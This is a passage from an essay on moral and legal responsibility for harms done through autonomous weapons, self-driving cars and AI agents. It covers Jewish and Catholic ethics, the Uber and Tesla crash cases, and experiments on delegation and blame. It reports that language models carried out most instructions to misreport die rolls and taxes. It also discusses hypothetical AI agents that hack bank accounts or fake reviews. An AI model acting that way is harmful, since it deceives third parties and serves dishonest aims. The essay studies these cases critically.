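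This doesn't help with Sparrow's case, which involves no tragic choice, because killing soldiers who have surrendered is simply wrong. Danaher's argument applies better to an episode that Shlomo Brody, an Orthodox rabbi, recounted in the journal Sapir in 2023. Twenty years earlier, Israeli intelligence had learned that the leaders of Hamas were meeting in a three-storey apartment building in Gaza. A bomb big enough to destroy the building would probably have killed dozens of civilians. Avi Dichter, the head of the Shin Bet security service, thought such a strike was proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, did not, and said he had to be able to look at himself in the mirror afterwards. The prime minister sided with Yaalon, and the air force fired a smaller missile at the top floor. The meeting was on the ground floor, and everyone escaped.

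Each man had a serious argument, and if people should be relieved of any decision, this looks like one, but Brody thinks it is exactly the sort they must keep.

### Jewish and Catholic objections

Brody objects to autonomous weapons because nobody would have to give a moral account of the decision to kill. He thinks a convention could settle who is legally responsible, for example by holding the last human decision-maker liable, and he doesn't assume that machines would decide worse than people. Jewish ethics, as he describes it, contains many values that can conflict in war, such as the dignity of every human being, the duty to protect one's own people, and courage. No formula ranks them for every case. Someone therefore has to judge, justify the judgment to others and learn from it, and Brody regards this as a central part of moral life.

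He accepts self-driving cars, because a driver about to crash has no time to deliberate anyway. He also accepts AI systems that identify targets or estimate how many civilians are nearby. The same reasoning could also allow autonomous weapons that intercept incoming missiles in seconds, since a human would not deliberate in that situation either.

In *Jewish Law, Techno-Ethics, and Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Berman (2020) is more worried about who carries out the order. In the first book of Samuel, King Saul tells his guards to kill the priests of Nob, but they refuse, and he has to find someone else to do it. Berman concludes that the possibility of refusal is a moral safeguard, and that it conflicts with any army's wish for weapons that obey. He also discusses King David, who hid his part in Uriah's death behind a chain of subordinates. An army of robots would give a ruler an even longer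 chain to hide behind, and he could turn that army against his own citizens.

Berman doubts that anyone would or could program a weapon to object on grounds of conscience. Now that AI systems do refuse some requests, it looks more likely that someone could. But there is still strong reason to doubt that anyone would, because a government that can commission a weapon's software can also require that the refusals be removed.

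Brody and Berman therefore disagree about what a human adds. Brody thinks it is a reasoned justification, which a general can provide from headquarters, while Berman thinks it is the presence at the killing of someone who might refuse, and who has a body and can be punished. Berman suggests that two soldiers be present whenever an army uses an armed drone, partly on the model of the biblical rule that no one may be executed on the word of a single witness. He also thinks responsibility for an autonomous attack can't clearly be assigned to anyone, whereas Brody thinks the law can assign it.

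Berman limits his objection to offensive weapons and treats land mines as permissible self-defence. Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are impermissible because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill. Sparrow's view is more convincing, given how many bystanders tripped the wires of spring guns.

Rabbis disagree about autonomous weapons. Berman cites a ruling by Rabbi Daniel Nevins that requires human direction for lethal force, but reports that Rabbi Michael Abraham, who wrote about winnowing and watermills, endorses autonomous weapons.

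The Catholic Church's position is close to Nevins's. *Antiqua et nova*, which two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, objects that autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment. It repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban and his statement that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." It also insists that people remain responsible for the decisions they make with AI. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV accused political and military leaders of evading responsibility by delegating decisions about life and death to machines.

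The popes agree with Sparrow about the ban but not about the reason for it. Leaders can evade a responsibility only if they have it. So if Leo is right, leaders remain to blame after they delegate the decision, and there is no responsibility gap, at least for them.

### Which premise has to go

Each reply to Sparrow requires a concession. Himmelreich has to say that the officer is responsible for a risk but not, strictly, for the deaths. Tigard has to give up the idea that our practices of blame depend on facts about who is responsible. Kiener has to accept a kind of responsibility that doesn't include blame. Königs and Danaher have to drop the premise that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for every death.

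Sparrow's defenders agree that an officer is responsible for the harm stray shells do, although he doesn't control where each one lands. To excuse him when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, they have to say that knowingly putting people's lives at risk stops being blameworthy if whoever or whatever kills them makes decisions. The case of the child with the rifle is a strong reason to reject that claim.

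Their argument is weakest when the risk is known. Suppose that in realistic trials a weapon attacks the wrong people on one mission in 2,000. An officer who launches it once can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong. An army that launches it 10,000 times should expect about five such attacks, and the chance of none is less than 1 per cent. Its generals know that the weapon will kill the wrong people, though not whom or when, much as Himmelreich's killer knows that one of his captives will die. If well-trained soldiers would do better, or if the generals could easily have made the weapon safer, they are to blame for the deaths.

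The generals have a good defence if they took every reasonable precaution and the weapon does better than soldiers would. Even then there may be no responsibility gap. Himmelreich counts something as a gap only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. If we apply that test to blame, a drone that makes an understandable mistake leaves no gap, because we wouldn't blame a pilot for the same mistake.

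Sparrow's own case is different, because his weapon identified the soldiers as surrendering and killed them anyway. A pilot who did that would be a murderer. If everyone behind the weapon had been careful, nobody deserves the blame that the pilot would have, so there is a real responsibility gap. But the gap is much narrower than Sparrow suggests, and it justifies a ban only if one massacre that nobody is to blame for is worse than several that somebody is to blame for.

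An unknown risk adds little to the responsibility gap. A commander who doesn't know how often a weapon attacks the wrong people is usually aware that he doesn't know, and launching it anyway is reckless. He has an excuse only if he had good reason to be confident in the weapon and turned out to be wrong.

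## The car that drives itself: ox, pit, driver or manufacturer

Like those generals, companies that put large numbers of self-driving cars on the road can be fairly sure that some of the cars will kill people. But these deaths are accidents, and the argument afterwards is usually about who should pay. Several rabbis have looked for an answer in Exodus, which has rules for dangerous oxen and uncovered pits.

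### The ox and the pit

If a man's ox gores another man's ox to death and has never gored before, its owner pays half the loss. If he knew that it gored and failed to guard it, he pays the whole loss. The sages considered him to know after three earlier gorings, provided witnesses had warned him about them. Rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019) explains in *From Mishpatim to MobileEye* that an owner has no reason to expect a docile animal to go on a rampage, but he has to take precautions with a violent one.

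An ox also does damage in ordinary ways, by trampling things or eating them. The owner pays in full if this happens on somebody else's land, but nothing if it happens in a public place, where people are supposed to look after their own goods.

A person who opens a pit and leaves it uncovered pays for an ox or donkey that falls in. He pays because he made the hazard, whether or not he owns it. The sages exempted him from paying for objects that break in the pit or for a person who dies there.

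A moving object can also count as a pit. The Talmud discusses a chicken that hops about with a string caught on its foot, breaking things. If a person tied the string on, he pays for the damage. Rav Huna bar Manoah explains that the string is his pit, though it is moved around by feet other than his own.

### Whose property, and whose hazard?

In Jewish law, the driver of an ordinary car usually counts as doing the damage with his own body. Queens Jewish Link traces this to a ruling by the Rosh about a wedding guest who rode his horse fast into the bridegroom's horse. The guest argued that anyone may ride on a public road. The Rosh replied that nobody may gallop there, and made him pay as if he had struck the bridegroom's horse himself. The *Chazon Ish* objected that a rider is only something the horse carries. But some later rabbis think that even he would hold a car's driver directly responsible,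 because the driver controls the car.

Yosef Zvi Rimon, an Israeli rabbi quoted in Queens Jewish Link, thinks this changes when the car controls itself. The car is then property that causes damage, like a goring bull, and its owner would seem to be liable. Rimon imagines the owner protesting that somebody else programmed it. One could answer that he should have made sure the programmer's work was good enough. Rimon thinks the matter depends on an old question about why owners are liable for damage their property causes. If they are responsible unless something beyond their control happened, the car's owner pays, but if they are responsible only for negligence, someone has to show that he was negligent.

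A taxi company with 500 cars could reasonably have an expert examine the software. A family would find it much harder to check the programmer's work, so if liability requires negligence, a private owner who installs the car's updates will rarely have to pay damages.

Michael Abraham classifies the car differently in *Autonomous Car*, a short answer on his website. He rejects the comparison with arrows because no direct force is involved. He would treat the car either as an animal that tramples things or as a moving pit, and in practice as a covered pit, since it has devices to prevent accidents. The person responsible pays only if the victim couldn't have protected himself; otherwise the loss is the victim's own fault.

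Abraham doesn't say who is responsible, and his two comparisons point to different people. The owner pays for a trampling animal, but whoever made the hazard pays for a pit, which suggests the manufacturer. The pit is a good model for deciding who should pay but a poor one for deciding how much, because if its limits were applied strictly, nobody would owe anything for a dented car or a dead pedestrian.

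The longest treatment is *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (Nevins, 2019), a responsum, or formal legal opinion, that a committee of the Conservative movement approved by 18 votes to none. Nevins starts from the principle that there is no agency for wrongdoing. Under this principle, someone who sends a fire with a competent adult does not have to pay for the damage. In the Talmud, the question arises whether the principle also protects a man whose courtyard "acquires" something that isn't his. Ravina says it applies only when the agent is himself bound by the law, and Rav Sama says it applies only when the agent could have refused. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable.

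Nevins thinks that today's machines resemble the courtyard, and that liability therefore stays with the people who use them. This would close the gap in the Mishnah, where nobody pays if a child carries the fire, but it doesn't settle which person is liable. Nevins lists the designers, the manufacturer, the seller and the user, and concludes that whoever is most responsible for the particular action should be liable, with some way of sharing the damages. In his earlier article he suggested that the person closest to the action might pay at least part of the damages, and then sue whoever built the system if it was defective.

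He also discusses two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, who are more lenient towards users. They rely partly on Nachmanides' distinction between ploughing with an ox and urging on a loaded donkey. The ox is under a yoke, so its work is the ploughman's, but the donkey walks by itself, so the man urging it on has less control. A passenger who tells a car where to go is more like the man with the donkey. Sprung and Malka also compare the damage to a death by "second force", and road users to people running in a park, who all accept some risk of collisions. They conclude that users should not pay for freak accidents they couldn't have anticipated.

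This is fair to passengers, who do not pay for the damage when a taxi driver crashes. But the argument from second force would give the manufacturer an even stronger defence, since its act is further from the crash, and if everyone is protected, the victim has to pay for the damage.

Treating the car as an ox also raises difficulties. Nevins notes a dispute over whether the half payment is compensation or a fine. The accepted view is that it is a fine, which a person who admits to the damage doesn't have to pay. The owner of a self-driving car might therefore owe nothing if he reported the crash himself, which would encourage honesty but leave the victim without compensation.

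An owner might even be less liable for a more intelligent machine. In *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*, Grossman (2024) recalls that an owner paid for damage by his ox but not by his slave, because the sages feared that an angry slave would burn a neighbour's grain to make his master pay. Grossman thinks one could argue the same about a truly intelligent AI system. He also finds no technical reason to hold its creator liable after handing it over. But he sees a powerful counterargument that if nobody pays, nobody has an incentive to make such systems safe. He notes that rabbis have sometimes created new rules of liability to meet a pressing need.

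The rule about warnings may be the most useful part of these laws, though it needs adapting. One ox's record is little evidence of how another ox will behave, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so three crashes of one kind are a warning about all of them. The manufacturer gets this warning because it collects the data, while an owner whose own car has always behaved well may never get it. If the ox's owner pays in full because he was warned, the manufacturer resembles him more than the car's buyer does.

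### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. A television talent show was streaming on her phone, and she was looking down until about a second before the impact.

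The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software's classification of her changed several times, among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change it discarded her previous movements, so it couldn't predict her path. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it did detect the danger, it waited a second before acting, because Uber had built in a delay to guard against false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

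The Board nevertheless found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per test car to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones.

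In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor who reviewed the case, found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for human operators who have only limited control over an automated system. They protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the person inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes, although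 the automation had helped make them likely.

Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had a brake pedal, and her entire job was to watch the road, so she deserves some of the blame. But people are known to be bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and the Board criticised Uber for doing too little about it. Uber used a tired or bored human as its last safety device, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and didn't check that she was paying attention. By Thompson's standard, its executives didn't need to know about Vasquez's phone to be responsible, because they should have expected some driver to look at one.

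The blame therefore fell on roughly the right parties but was badly divided among them. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges, partly because her carelessness was easy to prove. A camera had filmed it, whereas Uber's carelessness was spread over years of design decisions and staffing plans.

### The dropped phone in Key Largo

In 2025 a civil jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided fault between a driver and the company that made his car. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had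 stopped there to look at the stars. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. In McGee's case, the plaintiffs had not been in the Tesla and had never agreed to rely on its software.

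They argued that the car had three design defects:

- Autopilot worked on roads like this one, although Tesla could have restricted it to suitable roads (a feature called geofencing).
- The car checked that the driver's hands were on the wheel, but had no camera to check that he was watching the road.
- Its emergency braking responded only to obstacles in its own lane.

They also said that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. The car's data supported their case. Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the victims, said in a podcast that the car never alerted McGee or used its emergency brakes.

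In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash. It pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he admitted he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. He had neither read nor followed the warnings. Tesla also said that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that the experts had never found a comparable car with all the missing features. Florida law does require jurors to judge a design by the state of the art when the car was made.

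The word "all" matters in that argument. General Motors had sold a driver-assistance system since 2017 that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, so at least two of the three features were technically possible. Tesla has a stronger point about the third, braking for things outside the lane. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car with such a system may brake for imaginary dangers and be hit from behind.

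Tesla's claim that McGee was the sole cause is weaker. An event can have several necessary causes, and his admission shows only that his inattention was one of them. A camera facing the driver is also there to catch inattention. As with the borstal officers and their escaping boys, a party can hardly say that the causal link was broken by something it should have guarded against. It is harder to tell whether a better design would have made a difference, since a man who grabs for his phone at 62 miles an hour might have done so in any car. Geofencing would probably have helped if he did it because he trusted the Tesla to cope, but if he would have done it anyway, only better braking could have saved Benavides Leon.

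The jurors also heard evidence about other Autopilot crashes. Tesla tried to exclude it, arguing that the crashes weren't similar enough, but the judge disagreed, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). This is much the same dispute as whether an ox has gored before. Earlier crashes show that Tesla had been warned, but only if they had the same sort of cause as this one.

### How the jury reached $243 million

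The jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set the compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, or $129 million in total. Tesla owed a third of this, less a fraction:

- 33 per cent of $59 million is about $19.5 million.
- 33 per cent of $70 million is $23.1 million.
- Together these come to about $42.6 million.

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. McGee's share of the compensation would have been about $86 million, but he was not a defendant, and Reuters (2025) reported that he would not pay it. He had twice Tesla's share of the fault, but the judgment added nothing to whatever he had already paid to settle.

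This split fits what happened better than the rule about the well-digger and the pusher, under which McGee would have paid all the damages as the direct actor. It also seems about right as a judgment of blame. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, but the jury still held Tesla responsible for its part. Cummings said Tesla had escaped responsibility until then because "the driver was the scapegoat".

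The punitive damages are harder to connect with the split. Cummings thought the jurors awarded them because of how Tesla handled the crash data, which she said it had deleted and tried to cover up. Tesla calls the cover-up story false and says the judge had found no bad faith, though Electrek reports that the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case. If Cummings is right about the jurors' reasons, most of the $243 million was punishment for what Tesla did after the crash, and we can infer little from it about how they saw Tesla's part in causing the crash.

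Tesla asked the judge to clear it, order a new trial or at least cut the award. It wanted total compensation reduced to $69 million, which would make its own share $23 million. It argued that Florida law allowed no punitive damages here, and otherwise capped them at three times the compensation. The cap reduces the punitive award only if McGee's share of the compensation is left out, because three times Tesla's share of the original $129 million is about $128 million, while three times the full amount is $387 million. Tesla also argued that the Constitution limited punitive damages to the amount of its share of the compensation.

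Judge Beth Bloom rejected all of this in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals, and several business groups filed a brief supporting it in July. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

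The business groups mainly worry that carmakers will leave out new safety features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. That would be a serious harm, since driver assistance can save lives. But the plaintiffs complained that Tesla sold a system that did most of the driving without making sure that someone was supervising it, not that Tesla had tried to make driving safer. A company can avoid that complaint either by ensuring supervision or by removing the system.

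### Duties set before the crash

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle in advance who is responsible for a crash. It applies to cars that the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely without a human watching the road. Its standard is that these cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The person in the driving seat of an authorised car is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person is not guilty of an offence if it speeds, jumps a red light or kills someone by driving badly. The user-in-charge still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and be fit to drive, and must take over within a set time when the car signals. Someone who ignores the signal loses the protection when the time runs out.

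A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. If the car breaks traffic rules or proves unsafe, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or holds back information it should disclose, and the penalty is heavier if somebody dies as a result. A licensed operator must oversee any car with nobody in charge on board.

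Most of this isn't yet in practical use. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, and said it planned to have the full Act, including the protection for people in the driving seat, in force in the second half of 2027.

The Act would not have protected McGee or Vasquez. Autopilot needs a driver who watches the road, so in British law McGee would have been driving, and a safety driver in a test car, like Vasquez, is also there to watch the road. The Act helps such people only indirectly, by making it a crime to market a driver-assistance system in a way that could make people think it drives itself. A company can still sell a car that does nearly all the driving and never apply for authorisation, so the moral crumple zone can persist in a large range of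 cases.

Even in an authorised car, the handover could become a crumple zone. A user-in-charge who has been reading for an hour may need time to understand what is happening on the road. If the regulations allow too little time, the law will make the human responsible again just as the car gets into trouble.

A jury that divides fault afterwards can consider what happened, including details legislators did not anticipate, such as the role of the accelerator pedal, and can find that both sides were careless. But the process is slow and unpredictable. Benavides Leon died in 2019, the jury decided in 2025, and the appeal was still going on in 2026. The process also depends on evidence that the manufacturer holds and on which parties are still in the case.

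Fixing the duties in advance changes what people may reasonably do, which a jury can't do. If the law allows a driver to look away, he isn't careless when he does, so there is no fault of his to divide. The company also knows before it sells the car that it can't use the driver's inattention as a defense. And the regulator can act after the first few near misses, without waiting for a death and a lawsuit.

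Someone still has to compensate the victim, and British law on this is close to Nevins's suggestion. Under a 2018 Act, when a car that is driving itself causes an accident, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Fault may still have to be divided, but that dispute is between the insurer and the manufacturer. In the Florida case, by contrast, the jury's division of fault left about $86 million of the victims' losses out of the judgment.

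## Letting a machine report the die roll: experiments on delegation and blame

Laws and philosophical theories address how people should divide responsibility when someone acts through an intermediary, while psychologists and economists have tested what people actually do. Their experiments show that people often behave worse when something else will do the deed for them, and that observers often blame them less. This raises the question of whether the observers are making a mistake.

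### Ten rolls and a dial

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a game in which lying was easy and profitable. Participants saw a die roll on a screen and earned as many cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

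The first experiment had 597 American participants. Some reported the die rolls themselves, and the others used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report for them.

| Method of reporting | What a dishonest participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter a false number | about 95% |
| Explicit rules | Write a rule, such as reporting a 6 for every 1 | about 75% |
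| Example data | Choose training data in which the reports were higher than the rolls | about 50% |
| General goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 596 people could either use the program or report the rolls themselves. About half used the program, and their honesty varied with the method in almost the same way as in the first experiment.

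Köbis and colleagues think this happens because people like to see themselves as honest. Someone who writes a rule that turns ones into sixes will almost certainly notice that it is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to mention lying. They had not expected honesty to fall among people who wrote rules, because the rules had to spell out the lie, but it fell from 95 to 75 per cent. Perhaps writing one dishonest rule is easier than repeatedly entering a false number.

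The figure of 15 per cent may exaggerate the dishonesty. The dial had seven settings, and only the "accuracy" end counted as honest. People often avoid the ends of a scale, and someone who stopped one notch short may not have thought of it as cheating. But the main results held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

### Asking a person or a program to lie

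In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human and one for a chatbot. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. Some only hinted at it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

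People, however, were less likely than chatbots to follow instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for doing what the writer of the instructions wanted. They ran the same comparison in a tax game, where participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35 per cent of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. Across the two games, people carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die game and about 60 per cent in the tax game.

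In the die game, reminding the models that dishonesty is wrong made a large difference only to GPT-4, the oldest of them. The most effective remedy was to add an outright ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's message, which a user who wants to cheat won't do. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are little evidence of how often current models would refuse. But they do illustrate Berman's worry about robot soldiers. Many of the human agents gave up money rather than lie for a stranger, and a user can avoid such refusals by choosing a more obedient agent.

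People also seek out obedient or selfish agents when the agents are human. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with someone, or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to hire the agents who gave away least, so they never had to ask anyone to be selfish. Köbis and colleagues found that participants who could choose an agent by its record of past reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

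### How much blame the go-between takes

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting the victims punish other players. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, sharing 20 points worth three Swiss francs each. Player A could give everyone 5 points, give himself and player B 9 each and the other two 1 each, or let B decide. One of the other two could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other three players.

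When A chose the unfair split himself, he lost 4.27 points on average. When he let B decide and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Many players seem to have expected this. Only 17 per cent of A players let B decide when nobody could punish them, but 56 per cent did when somebody could. Letting B decide also earned them more on average than making either choice themselves.

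In another version, A could leave the decision to a computerised die with a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair split, which was also how often the Bs had picked it. When the die picked the unfair split, A lost 2.98 points, less than the 4.64 he lost in this version for choosing it himself, but more than twice what he lost when B had picked it.

These figures give a rough idea of how much of the leniency is fair. Someone who takes a 40 per cent risk of an unfair result has arguably done 40 per cent as much wrong as someone who makes it certain. For the die, that would justify a punishment of about 1.9 points. Players who used it lost 2.98 points if it came up unfair and 0.56 if it came up fair, or about 1.5 on average. So the punishers reduced the blame by not much more than the loss of control would justify, though the punishment depended heavily on the roll. Players who relied on B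 lost 0.7 points on average, when the same reasoning would justify 1.7 (40 per cent of 4.27). The punishers may have expected the Bs to be kinder than they were. Otherwise, they must have excused A partly because another person had made the decision, much as in the Talmudic rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing.

*Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) found that blame shifted to the go-between even when he could only choose between two unfair results. This shift is harder to defend, because the delegator had already ruled out a fair result by handing over the choice, and so had no reason to hope that the go-between would do the right thing.

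### One case at a time

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold the rights to two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) gave people simplified versions of this case and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how unethical the larger company had been.

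People who saw only one case judged a company more harshly for raising the price of a pill from $3 to $9 (6.85) than for selling the drug to a firm that raised the price to $15 (5.05), although the sale left patients worse off. People who saw both cases side by side thought the sale was worse. The same reversal occurred in cases about a developer who left toxic waste in the ground and a power company that turned down its pollution controls.

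Paharia and colleagues made the final price $9 in every case, and 518 people read one version each. Raising the price directly scored 7.45 and selling the drug scored 5.85. The sale's score rose only to 6.35 when the company knew what the buyer would charge, and to 6.62 when the buyer was a contractor selling at an agreed price. But 43 other people, who rated all four versions, gave almost the same score to the direct increase, the sale with foreknowledge and the contract. They were more lenient only about the plain sale, where it was unclear what the company had known or controlled.

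This is the best evidence that some of the leniency is a mistake, although it comes from only 43 people. When people compare cases, they seem to excuse indirect harm only if the person who caused it may have had less knowledge or control, the two classical grounds for an excuse. When they see one case alone, they also excuse harm merely because it is indirect. This matters in court because a jury usually hears one case at a time.

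### Blaming the machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. If AI systems were like Bartling and Fischbacher's die, people who used them would instead get less protection from blame than people who used a human go-between.

One possible reason is that people blame an AI system but not a die. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants rated blame from 0 to 100 in stories about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at about 87 and the system's at 47. When the user had only told the system to make money, they rated the user's blame at about 50 and the system's at 74.

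Some of that drop is fair, since the second user had not asked for a crime. But another experiment described the same system as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, and the user's score fell to 28. The user had done exactly the same thing, so control can't explain this fall. People seem to have divided the blame among more parties just because the story mentioned more of them, and any company could describe its product that way.

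People don't always blame the machine more, however. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people about cars that a human and a machine drive together. When only one made a mistake, people blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less, which is how a driver becomes a moral crumple zone. The researchers fear that juries will therefore do too little to make such cars safer, and suggest that national safety laws may be necessary.

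In a real trial, jurors can't assign fault to the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for harms involving AI among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36 per cent gave the system a share in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then explained that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

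In 73 per cent of these answers, jurors gave at least part of the machine's share to the user or the victim, rather than leaving it all to the deployer, who might be expected to answer for the machine as an employer does for an employee. Often they had scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 27 per cent the user or the victim got more than proportional scaling would have given them. One juror first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the system. The second time, the juror assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user. The deployer's share fell although nobody had said anything in its favour. In places where a victim who is even slightly at fault can recover no damages, a change like this could decide the case.

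### Small stakes

A game in which people could gain at most 25 cents by lying is a risky basis for conclusions about banks or armies. The money came from a research budget, and many people who would cheat a research budget wouldn't cheat a customer. Larger sums, however, tempt people more. Behaviour in the die game predicts some real behaviour, such as dodging fares and deceptive selling, but mostly for people who report their own rolls. An employee who instructs an AI agent also has colleagues, and the agent may leave a record that an auditor can read. The studies of blame have a similar limit, since participants face no consequences for giving a fictional user a score of 28.

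Delegation doesn't always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people more prosocial in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. In other economic games, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were about as generous whether their partner had chosen to let a language model decide or the model had taken over at random. Köbis and colleagues found that 74 per cent of participants in their die and tax games would rather do the task themselves next time.

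The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable outside the laboratory. The difference between the dial and the explicit rules is more reliable, because it was very large and the stakes were the same for both.

### Leaving the wrong unspoken

A participant who turns the dial all the way to "maximize profit" deserves as much blame as someone who enters ten sixes by hand, even though he never told the program to lie. The program could earn more than the true total only by reporting numbers that hadn't come up. He knew how the game worked and could have left the dial on accuracy, so he had just as much knowledge and control. If he didn't stop to think how the program would make the extra money, he was at least careless, because he could have worked it out in a moment.

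The user who told an AI system to make money gave an equally vague instruction, but there are many honest ways to make money, and the user had no particular reason to expect a bank robbery. A blame score of 50 seems rather harsh. How much blame the user deserves depends much more on whether they could reasonably expect the system to reach the goal honestly than on how vague the instruction was.

Many real requests fall between these two. A shop owner with forty customers might tell an AI agent to get her 500 five-star reviews by Friday. She doesn't mention fake reviews, but forty customers won't write 500 honest ones, so she is in much the same position as the man with the dial. If she had asked only for more good reviews, the agent could have written to her customers, and she would have a much better excuse if it invented some instead. But she would lose that excuse if she saw 500 reviews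 on Friday and left them up, because she would then know what the agent had done and be choosing to profit from it, as Boonen did when he insisted on keeping the bitcoin.

A developer who sells such a dial deserves some of the blame too. Köbis and colleagues advise against designs that let users easily claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. In the die game, "maximize profit" could only mean lying, so a company that sold a product with that setting would be helping customers lie without having to ask for a lie. The program could instead ask users whether they want it to report false numbers. Some would still say yes, but probably far fewer than would choose "maximize profit", since about three-quarters of participants were honest when they had to write the rules themselves.

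## The coding agent that deleted a company's data: dividing the fault

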